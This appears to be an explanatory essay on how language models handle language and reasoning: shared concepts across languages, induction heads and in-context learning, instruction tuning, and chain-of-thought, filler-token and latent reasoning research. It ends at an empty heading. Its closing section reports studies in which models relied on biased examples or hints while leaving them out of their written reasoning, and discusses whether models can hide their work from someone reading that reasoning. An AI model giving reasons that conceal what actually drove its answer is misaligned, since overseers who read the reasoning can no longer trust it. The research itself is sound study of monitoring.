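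These results suggest that some of the English words the logit lens finds in middle layers may instead reflect a general default towards writing English, which is present before the patched state carries any content. If so, such a word is weak evidence that the model worked out the answer in English. The mill experiment is less vulnerable to this problem, because a signal that only sets the output language to French can't change the output from the word for "skirt" to the word for "mill".

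Qian and Scherrer's order differs from that of Dumas and colleagues, who could switch the answer to Italian before they could change the concept. The tasks may explain the difference. Dumas and colleagues looked only at the start of a single word, while Qian and Scherrer had the model write a whole passage, and it could look back at the language named in the prompt as it wrote. Both studies locate information at one position in the text, and the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

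### Facts that are easier to reach in one language

If models share concepts across languages, a fact learned in Korean should be available in English, but often it isn't. In *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, Kang and Kim (2025) asked four models factual multiple-choice questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests, both in the original language and in an English machine translation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

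| Model | Chinese | Same in English | Korean | Same in English | Arabic | Same in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 60.5 | 54.5 | 63.6 | 60.3 | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 59.1 | 65.5 | 62.8 | 71.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.7 | 52.8 | 69.6 | 62.1 | 79.9 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.7 | 61.2 | 78.1 | 67.6 | 83.8 | 77.5 |

The original language did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, even though English dominates the training of most models. Some of the gap may come from the translation, which can garble a name or lose a term that has no good English equivalent. But models can also do better in English. *Bridging the Language Gap*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, describes models that can answer a question in English by combining several facts but fail on the same question in another language. The paper asks whether the facts are missing or just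 inaccessible. They can't be missing altogether if the model knows the answer in one language.

Kang and Kim also told the models which language to think in. On the English versions of the Korean questions, telling Gemini to think in Korean and answer in English raised its score from 67.6% to 69.3%. On the Korean originals, telling it to think in English and answer in Korean lowered its score from 78.1% to 75.3%. The direction of the effect was consistent across models and languages, with a few exceptions, but the effect was small. Telling Gemini to think in Korean closed only about a sixth of the gap between its English and Korean scores. The results show that mentioning a language affects the answer, but nobody looked inside the models to check whether they reasoned in that language.

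*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* reports a related experiment that filled prompts with text in other languages to disrupt the internal language shown by the logit lens. Models that kept to one internal language did not reliably give better answers. Neither study provides much evidence about models that write out long chains of thought, where the reasoning is in a visible language.

A model can share concepts across languages and still recall some facts better in one language than in another. It may have one representation of a Korean king but connect it to a particular battle mainly when the question is in Korean, because its training text made that connection in Korean. Harrasse and colleagues also found weak points outside the shared layers. For example, their tokenizer split many Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers had to reassemble. A model can therefore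 have the right concept in its middle layers and still have trouble getting from the question to the concept, or from the concept to the answer.

### Thought, translation or a tilt towards English

The boldest interpretation of shared concepts is that the models have a form of thought that doesn't depend on language. The results for opposites support it best, because a representation of the operation taken from English also worked in French and Chinese. This shows that the model doesn't carry out the operation in the words of any one language. But the operation is simple, and the model learned it from text. A representation that English and Chinese share may still depend on features common to all the languages, such as having words for opposites. Tests that only compare languages with each other can't detect this dependence.

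A more modest explanation is that models share concepts across languages because words that translate each other appear in similar contexts. "Mill", "molino" and "moulin" all appear near words for flour, wind and grain, and a network with limited room can predict all three better if it stores what they have in common once. Translated documents in the training data would strengthen the connection, and EuroLLM's training included many. But they can't easily explain all the sharing, because Harrasse and colleagues trained their 12-layer models on ordinary web text. *The Same but Different*, a case study of English and Chinese models, also reports evidence that models use the same circuit for a grammatical process in both languages, which suggests that the sharing goes beyond matching words.

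This explanation of how the shared concepts arise is probably right, but it doesn't make them less useful. If learning to predict several languages leads a model to store what "small" means separately from the word, the model has acquired an abstraction. Lupyan and colleagues would expect much the same, since they think words teach a learner distinctions that it can then use in other ways. The explanation does undermine the idea that shared concepts are evidence of thinking that came before language, because in the models they came from language.

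The idea that models share concepts across languages, with a bias towards English, fits the widest range of results. Representations in the middle layers are closest to English words, English is the default output, and English steering vectors usually work best. All of this would be true if the model worked in English. But shared representations also form without any English, and patches that exclude English work as well as English ones for Chinese and Russian answers, which would be very surprising if the model worked in English. The strength of the bias varies with the training data and the model.

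### Does a speaker's language shape thought?

Kang and Kim compare the models' behaviour to linguistic relativity, also called the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis. Its strong form holds that people's language determines what they can think, and its weaker forms hold that a language makes some distinctions easier to notice or remember. The comparison is loose. Models seem to do better on Korean facts in Korean mainly because people have written more about those facts in Korean, whereas relativity concerns the effects of a language's words and grammar, which would remain even if every language had the same encyclopedias. Kang and Kim also point out that people who speak several languages can learn a fact in one and express it in another. In this respect, the models seem more tied to the language of the question than people are.

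The experiments that found shared concepts were not designed to find differences between languages, so they are limited evidence against relativity. Dumas and colleagues used simple words, many of them for things that people can draw, and they mention the German word "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature, as the sort of concept they did not test. Körner and colleagues used nouns with an established translation in each language. Averaging over languages also removes the kind of difference that interests relativists. For example, French uses "femme" for both a woman and a wife, but a concept averaged over languages that separate the two will tend to separate them as well.

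A model trained on many languages is a poor substitute for a person who speaks only one. Its concepts may be a blend that no single language would have produced, influenced more by English than by any other language. If so, a Korean user may get answers shaped partly by distinctions that English makes and Korean doesn't. Wendler and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest testing it with concepts whose emotional associations differ between languages. A more direct test of linguistic relativity would compare models trained on texts with the same content, each in a different language.

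## Were in-context learning and instruction following single unlocks?

People often describe the recent history of AI as two sudden steps. In 2020 GPT-3 picked up new tasks from a few examples, and in 2022 ChatGPT did what ordinary users asked of it. An unlock is a single change that makes a wide range of abilities available at once. Some people think language was an unlock for our ancestors, and if either of these steps was one, AI has already been through something like it. An unlock should have four features.

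- One identifiable change: researchers can say what separates a system that has the abilities from one that doesn't.
- A sharp onset: the abilities appear over a short period instead of building up slowly.
- Wide effects: many unrelated tasks improve, including some that nobody had in mind.
- Loss on removal: if someone takes the change away, the abilities go too.

It also matters where the onset is sharp. An ability can appear suddenly while a single model trains, or between a smaller model and a larger one, or it can seem sudden only to users who hadn't followed the research.

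### What GPT-3 could pick up from examples

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to each task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead used in-context learning, putting examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and leaving the model's weights unchanged. The table gives the percentage of problems that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got right.

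| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove stray characters from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restore a word such as "lyinevitab" | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Read a reversed word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Add four-digit numbers | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Multiply two-digit numbers | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Complete analogies from a US college entrance test | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

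Brown and colleagues infer that GPT-3 learned to solve the word puzzles from the prompt, because it could rarely solve them without examples and its training text is unlikely to have contained them. But GPT-3 got more than half of the analogies right without any examples, when guessing would get 20%, so the examples may mainly have shown it what kind of answer to give. Brown and colleagues leave open how often a model learns a new task from its prompt rather than recognising one from its training.

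The effects were wide, since the tests covered more than two dozen existing datasets as well as new tasks. But the onset was less sharp than it seemed, because when Brown and colleagues trained eight models of increasing size, scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly. Arithmetic was an exception. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition right about half the time, and GPT-3 got it right every time. But GPT-3 was more than 13 times as large, with no model in between, so we can't tell from the results whether the ability arrived suddenly or gradually. Researchers had also seen a weaker form of in-context learning in GPT-2, the previous model.

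### How an induction head works

There is better evidence of a sudden change inside the models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Two heads in different layers can work together to continue a repeated sequence. For example, if each word is one token and a story that contains "Mrs Dursley" later reaches "Mrs" again, the two heads can help the model predict "Dursley".

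1. In an early layer, one head copies information from each token into the next. The model's internal state at "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came just before it.
2. When the text reaches the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer compares it with these records and finds a match at "Dursley". This second head is the induction head.
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" forward, which makes it more probable as the next token.

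The first step is necessary because the word "Dursley" doesn't itself show what came before it. A standard one-layer model therefore can't form induction heads.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test for it with random sequences that no model could have memorised. They show the model $n$ random tokens twice in a row and measure how much attention a head gives to the right place. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write this score as

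$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\alpha\big(x_i,\,x_{i-(n-1)}\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention from token $x_i$ in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. A perfect induction head would score 1.

Some induction heads do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one that helped with translation by attending to the matching place in an earlier sentence in another language. Another head matched patterns: when the text reached "January bird", it attended mainly to the earlier "April fish", which also names a month and an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. On such problems, it gave about 65% of its attention to the correct earlier lines. These examples make it plausible that an elaborate form of copying explains some of what GPT-3 did with its prompts.

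### A sharp onset, early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much easier it becomes to predict text further into a passage:

$$\text{in-context learning} = \text{loss at token 50} - \text{loss at token 500}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual token. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference between the loss early in a passage and the loss late in it rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the actual token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as early on, since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$. For large models, the rise took only 1–2% of training.

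Induction heads formed during the same period. Single-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the average loss, whereas something like learning arithmetic would barely affect it. The change also brought a characteristic mistake, making the models worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

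Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning, since the two could appear together but have separate causes. When they disabled the induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They also altered the network so that a single head could use information about a token and the one before it. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a small model that learned to label items from examples. The model's loss suddenly fell almost to zero as induction heads formed. Cutting the direct link between the first-layer heads and the output lowered its accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so its performance depended mostly on the second-layer induction heads.

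In small models, therefore, in-context learning appears abruptly and disappears when the heads are removed. The evidence is weaker for what impressed people about GPT-3, its ability to learn tasks from examples. Olsson and colleagues didn't disable heads in their largest models, where their evidence is mainly correlational, and they measured overall loss instead of success at particular tasks. Aoyama and colleagues note that Yin and Steinhardt attribute learning tasks from examples to a different set of heads.

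Model size is a bigger problem for the idea that induction heads explain GPT-3's success. Olsson and colleagues found about the same final level of in-context learning in models of very different sizes, and Aoyama and colleagues found that size doesn't affect when induction heads appear. The smaller models that Brown and colleagues tested almost certainly had induction heads too, yet they were much worse at learning tasks from a prompt. The sudden formation of induction heads may have been necessary for GPT-3's abilities, but it can't explain why GPT-3 did better than the smaller models.

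### Which features of the data matter

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on pictures of handwritten characters to find out why models learn from context (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*). Each sequence showed eight characters, each with a number as its label, and then a ninth character for the network to label. A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. In some sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the network could also find it and copy its label. In the test, the characters were new and their labels changed from one sequence to the next, so memorised labels were useless.

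The networks learned from context only if their training included both enough of these "bursty" sequences and many rarely seen characters. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning, as did giving each character several possible labels, as long as the label stayed the same within a sequence. These changes all make memorising harder or less useful compared with copying.

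Most of the networks either memorised or learned from context, but a language model has to do both. The exception came when Chan and colleagues made some characters far more common than others, according to

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

where $x$ is a character's rank, 1 for the most common. With $\alpha = 1$, the second most common character appears half as often as the first and the tenth a tenth as often. The networks then memorised the common characters and still learned new ones from context. Word frequencies in many languages follow roughly the same curve.

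| Property | In language | In the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | A surname fills one chapter and is absent from most books | A character appears three times in one sequence |
| Many rare items | Most words are rare | Over a thousand characters, each seen seldom |
| Changing meanings | "Bank" means different things in different texts | A character has several possible labels |
| Skewed frequencies | A few words are extremely common | A few characters are extremely common |

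All four properties are features of language, but data can have them without being language. The pictures in these experiments showed letters, but the network received only shapes and numbers. Chan and colleagues point out that everyday experience has similar properties, since people and objects also tend to appear in clusters. Their results agree with the experiments on brackets and automata, in which useful structure didn't have to come from language. The design of the network also mattered, since older recurrent networks with as many parameters never did better than chance at learning from context, even with the same data.

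Aoyama and colleagues studied when induction heads form in language models. They generated artificial text and controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably it was followed by the same token as before. When about 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed only 10% or 20% of the time. In fully artificial sequences, frequent and reliable repetition was enough for induction heads to form, provided that each token also affected which token was likely to come next. Skewed frequencies and word-like categories mattered only in borderline cases.

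They also found that the timing is predictable. If each update to the weights uses $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, induction heads appear after about

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

tokens. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, this comes to about 46 million tokens for 16 sequences per update and 410 million for 512. The formula held for models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. A sudden change can therefore be quite predictable, and this one doesn't wait for the model to reach some particular level of skill in language.

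### More than one way to learn from a prompt

Later research suggests that in-context learning is a family of strategies. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on several simple problems, including predicting the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. A network can either infer which of its training urns the balls probably came from, or estimate the mix of colours from scratch using the balls drawn so far.

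Suppose training included only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%. Ten draws from a new urn then give six red and four blue. These draws are 81 times as likely to come from the first urn as from the second, so a network that treats the new urn as one of those two gives red a probability of about 89% on the next draw. A network that estimates the new urn's proportion afresh might use $(6+1)/(10+2)$, or about 58%, which is much more sensible for an unfamiliar urn.

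Training on more urns made the networks rely more on fresh estimates. But with a moderate number of urns, a network often estimated afresh at first and then, with further training, switched to relying on the urns it knew. Wurgaft and colleagues explain that memorising fits the training data better but is more complex, so a network memorises only when the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity. A model can lose the ability to handle new cases while its training score improves, which we wouldn't expect if that ability were a permanent unlock.

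The sharpness of the onset also depends on the form of attention the network uses. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed how a network learns the first step of an induction head, copying from the previous token. With the usual form of attention, the theory predicts that copying appears suddenly at a certain amount of training data. With linear attention, a simpler form, the network first learns to attend to everything equally, then gradually develops the copying pattern.

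*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) traces the formation of an induction head in a very simple model to three numbers, which always grow in the same order. In this model, the time until the induction head appears increases with the square of the context length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long. But Aoyama and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text form induction heads after fewer updates when contexts are longer. They suggest that longer passages do make the right token harder to find, but that the added repetition and text per update outweigh this.

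### Training a model to do what people ask

GPT-3 could do many tasks but often didn't do what people asked. When asked in French to write a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story requests. This is a reasonable continuation, since a web page with one writing exercise may well contain others.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

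1. People wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. People ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, using about 31,000 prompts.

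The first step is a form of instruction tuning, and the other two train the model on human preferences. On requests from OpenAI's customers, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 needed.

For following these requests, a small amount of training made up for a hundredfold difference in size. But most of the requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, where answering the question at all counts for a great deal, so the raters' preferences don't show that the small model knew more or reasoned better than GPT-3. A version of GPT-3 ten times the size of the small InstructGPT got fewer than one in ten three-digit additions right, and nothing in the comparison suggests that instruction tuning had fixed this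 weakness.

Comparing models of the same size is a better test of what the training added. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of instruction following. A good prompt could recover some of the benefit without further training. GPT-3 could also answer questions about computer code and write in French, but it needed more careful prompting. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in both areas although its extra training contained very little of either. The simplest explanation is that pretraining had already produced these abilities and the later training made them easier to use.

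Better access to existing abilities doesn't quite explain all the effects of instruction training. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. The improvement may still come from better use of an existing ability, since training a model only to continue text does little to favour a faithful summary over a plausible one. Ouyang and colleagues also found that preference training lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, and they had to mix ordinary text prediction into the training to limit the losses.

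Instruction following has wide effects, but it fits the other marks of a single unlock less well. It came from a sequence of training steps, and others had already fine-tuned models on written instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two public collections of such instructions, FLAN and T0, raters clearly preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models, partly because the collections contained few of the open-ended requests that customers made. So the choice of examples mattered as well as the general idea. Much of the ability is also available without the extra training to anyone who knows how to prompt the model.

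The change seemed most sudden to the public. Lupyan remarks that people were indifferent to GPT-3 but amazed by its fine-tuned successor, ChatGPT. Some of the difference was due to access, since OpenAI had admitted most early users of its models from a waiting list, whereas anyone could use ChatGPT.

### Are emergent abilities just in-context learning?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. Researchers have since catalogued 137 such abilities, though the sudden appearance of some may depend on how the tests score answers. In 2023 Lu and colleagues argued that most of them come from in-context learning combined with knowledge of language, and are not separate abilities.

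If this argument is right, a model should lose most of these abilities when its prompt contains no examples. GPT-3's results on word puzzles fit this prediction well, and so does its drop from 25.5% to 4.0% on four-digit addition. But on multiplication, GPT-3 kept about two-thirds of its score without examples. It also did significantly better across the arithmetic tests without examples than any of the smaller models did with them. Learning from examples can't explain that difference, so the larger model must have gained something else from its size or training.

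Models that follow instructions seem to be another counterexample, since they manage many tasks without examples. A defender of the argument could answer that instruction tuning merely teaches a model to treat a request as it would a set of examples. That may be true, but "in-context learning" would then cover almost any use of a prompt. The claim would be hard to refute and would explain much less, because we would still need to know why some models can use a prompt to do arithmetic and others can't. And if in-context learning is itself several competing strategies, as Wurgaft and colleagues' results suggest, tracing an ability back to it doesn't identify a single cause.

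Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, suggest judging emergence by what happens inside a model instead of by jumps in test scores. Following Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, they look for a compact internal mechanism that explains the ability, and for evidence that changing the mechanism changes the behaviour. Most of the 137 abilities have not been tested this way. Induction heads, the clearest known case of a sudden internal change, do well by this standard, at least in small models. But they don't meet Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence because small models have them too, so they are not among the abilities that made larger models seem so surprising.

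Lu and colleagues were right to warn that a model may not have acquired each of 137 listed abilities separately. Their argument is strongest for GPT-3 and its contemporaries on tasks where a few examples make the rule clear. It provides little evidence about later models that were also trained to reason.

### New ability, better access or gradual gain?

Models gain the ability to continue a repeated pattern when induction heads form, and in small models this change comes close to having all four marks. If AI has had a single unlock, this is the best candidate. But it happens early in the training of ordinary models, and it depends on a suitable network and suitable data. The gain people noticed in 2020 was mostly gradual. Larger models made better use of the examples in their prompts, and the improvement looked like a sudden break because GPT-3 was so much larger than its predecessors.

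Instruction following mainly gave people better access to abilities that pretraining had already produced. This made a huge practical difference, because a skill that only an expert can get a model to use does little for most people. It also means that the date the public discovered language models is a poor guide to when the models acquired their abilities.

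## Does writing out reasoning in words make models think better?

People often work through a hard problem in words, silently or on paper. A language model does something similar when it writes a chain of thought before its answer. If models reason better this way because they reason in words, that would support the view that language is a tool for thinking. But writing also gives a model more computation and a place to store intermediate results, and a model might get both without words.

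### How a written step helps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes an example about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that answers straight away gets 27, while a model that writes out its reasoning gets the right answer, 9.

1. The model reads the problem and writes "23 − 20 =". Every token it reads or writes passes through the same fixed stack of layers.
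2. It works out the difference on the way up the stack and writes "3".
3. The "3" is now part of the input, so even the lowest layer can use it, and the whole stack is available for working out 3 + 6 = 9.

If the model doesn't write the "3", it has to do the subtraction in one layer and the addition in a later one. Results can only pass from earlier layers to later ones, so a long enough calculation needs more layers than the model has. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares writing out intermediate results to a person doing mathematics in a notebook.

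*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much writing out intermediate steps adds to what a transformer can compute. The table summarises its main results for an input of $n$ tokens.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems solvable in a fixed number of parallel rounds |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
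| About $n$ | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can track, one symbol at a time |
| A power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Some of the differences between the rows rest on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

Writing out steps helps a model track the order of five shuffled cups, because it can record the new order after every shuffle. A model that doesn't write out steps can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for a thousand shuffles and twenty for a million, so a model with a fixed number of layers will have too few for a long enough sequence, unless there is a shortcut that nobody has found.

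Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a version of this problem. Models that wrote down the order after each shuffle learned to solve it. Models that answered directly mostly stayed near 20% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing. A third group was trained on the correct intermediate orders but never got them back as input. These models didn't learn to solve the problem either, so the benefit came from reusing the intermediate results and not just from learning what they should be.

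The theory doesn't require the chain of thought to be in language. In Li and colleagues' main proof, it is a list of ones and zeros, each recording the output of one logical operation. The theory also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. It can't fully explain the apples example, because a network with dozens of layers can easily do two small sums in one pass. The model that answered 27 had probably not learned to do so.

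Signals in a brain can travel in loops, so a person can reuse an intermediate result without putting it into words, even silently. A standard transformer can send a result back to its lower layers only by writing it down. Models may therefore need written steps for a reason that doesn't apply to people, so their dependence on a chain of thought is poor evidence that people depend on inner speech.

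### From worked examples to rewards

Wei and colleagues got models to write out their reasoning just by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of a version of GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%. On problems that needed only one operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without writing out its reasoning, but on a set that needed several, its score rose from 42.2% to 94.7%.

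Small models gained nothing from writing out their reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. The examples in the prompt show a model how to lay out an argument, but solving the problem still requires understanding it and getting each step right.

Reasoning training replaces the examples with rewards. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model called R1-Zero from a base model, without first showing it any sample solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded answers that were correct and that kept the reasoning separate from the final answer. The training method then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the other answers to the same question:

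$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring the reward for layout. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets $A_i \approx 1.7$ and each wrong one about $-0.6$. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely, and the reward doesn't depend on how the model reasons.

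On AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for strong school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Its reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly started using "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. When the researchers doubled the maximum answer length late in training, the length and accuracy of its answers both jumped.

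School competitions are no longer a demanding test for the best models, which have since settled open problems in mathematics.

### Would dots do as well?

Wei and colleagues checked whether the words mattered by changing the worked examples they gave to LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. The table shows its scores on GSM8K.

| What the examples contained | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
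| The answer only | 6.5 |
| Reasoning in sentences, then the answer | 14.3 |
| Terse reasoning, then the answer | 11.1 |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4 |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4 |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1 |

Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help LaMDA, so the examples weren't simply reminding it of relevant knowledge. Extra tokens alone didn't help either. Equations did help on easier problems, but GSM8K problems are hard to turn into an equation in one step. In one of them, Mike scores 4 points in 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. Asked for an equation, LaMDA multiplied the minutes by 25% and answered 6. When it reasoned in sentences, it first worked out that the second score was 5, then added the two scores to get 9. Here the sentences seem to have helped LaMDA mainly to understand the question.

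However, dots can help if a model has learned to use them. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, gave a small transformer lists of two-digit codes and asked whether any three added up to zero, ignoring carries and keeping only the last digit of each sum. For example, 10, 73 and 27 do, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. The model got every problem right with a row of dots before the answer, but failed without them, even with five times as much training.

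The dots work because each one has its own set of hidden states. The model can add the first and second codes at one dot and the first and third at another, and a later layer can then check every sum against the remaining codes. This lets the model do more computation in parallel but no more steps in sequence, since the written token is a dot whatever the model has computed. Dots therefore can't help a model that has run out of layers while following the cups. Pfau and colleagues also had to train the model on written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. The model did not learn to use dots from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones.

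Some large models have since learned to use such "filler tokens" without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions such as: if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? Solving this takes four steps, which give 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Adding filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on a test of adding a number to a fact, so the meaning of the filler didn't matter. Filler helped DeepSeek V3 much less when it had to recall two facts and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, raising its score only from 21% to 24%.

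The researchers could also see some of the hidden work by applying the logit lens to the model's hidden states at the dots. For the sums of two facts, the first number appeared early in the row of dots, the second appeared later, and the total appeared just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the total did not. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers as when the model answered directly, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

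Brauer and colleagues show that at least part of the benefit of a chain of thought doesn't depend on words. But all their problems were short, and filler can't do everything that written steps can. The results fit well with the theory that filler gives a model more space, while written steps also give it more depth.

### Feeding back a state instead of a word

A model could gain computational depth without words by reusing its internal states. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, with a method called Coconut. The model uses its last hidden state as the next input, instead of picking a token and feeding it back in.

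A model loses information when it picks a word. If three roads leave a town and only one reaches the coast, writing "take the north road" commits the model to one road, while a hidden state can represent all three and give more weight to the promising ones. Hao and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They gave it statements about how concepts were related and asked a question that required finding a path through them. When GPT-2 reasoned in writing, it often stated links that didn't exist or followed a path to the wrong place. Replacing more of the writing with hidden states made it more accurate.

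Hao and colleagues cite evidence that the brain's language network is mostly inactive during reasoning as a reason for having a model reason without words. But their model learned to do this from written reasoning. Training began with full written solutions, and at each stage the researchers replaced one more written step with hidden states. CODI, the other main method, trains a student model that reasons without words to match the hidden states of a teacher model that reasons in words, as *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains.

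These methods have not been shown to work at the scale of written reasoning. According to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), they typically use only about ten hidden-state steps, whereas R1-Zero writes up to thousands of tokens. It is also unclear whether the hidden states always produce the benefit. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues that, in a chess model trained this way, the benefit comes from changes to the weights and not from the states the model passes back to itself.

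Another design doesn't need written solutions to start from. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a language model that runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token, so it can use more computation on harder problems. More repetitions greatly improved its scores on reasoning tasks, though the researchers trained only one such model at scale and call it a proof of concept. This model still learned from text. The Tiny Recursive Model does something similar with no text at all, but it can only solve the kinds of puzzle it was trained on.

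So a network can carry out a long calculation without using words. But words have a practical advantage. A model that has learned to predict text can already continue an argument, and it can learn from the millions of solutions people have written down, whereas a network that passes hidden states to itself has to learn what to put in them.

Which language a model reasons in also seems to matter little. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning. When DeepSeek rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, its reasoning became easier to read but the model did slightly worse.

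### What the writing leaves out

A chain of thought isn't a full record of how a model reached its answer. Brauer and colleagues review several experiments on this. Turpin and colleagues biased the examples in a prompt, and the models gave plausible reasons for their answers without ever mentioning the bias. Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions. In many settings, reasoning models that relied on a hint disclosed it less than 20% of the time, but in some settings they did so much more often.

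These omissions don't show that the written steps are useless. A person who has seen the answer to a sum can still work through it honestly without mentioning that they saw it. How much the writing matters probably depends on the problem. If a problem needs more steps than the model has layers, some of the work has to pass through the text. Emmons and colleagues argue that when a model needs its chain of thought for a task, it struggles to hide what it is doing from someone reading that text. On easier problems, the model can reach its answer before it writes anything, and the text may do little more than justify that answer.

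### When writing makes things worse

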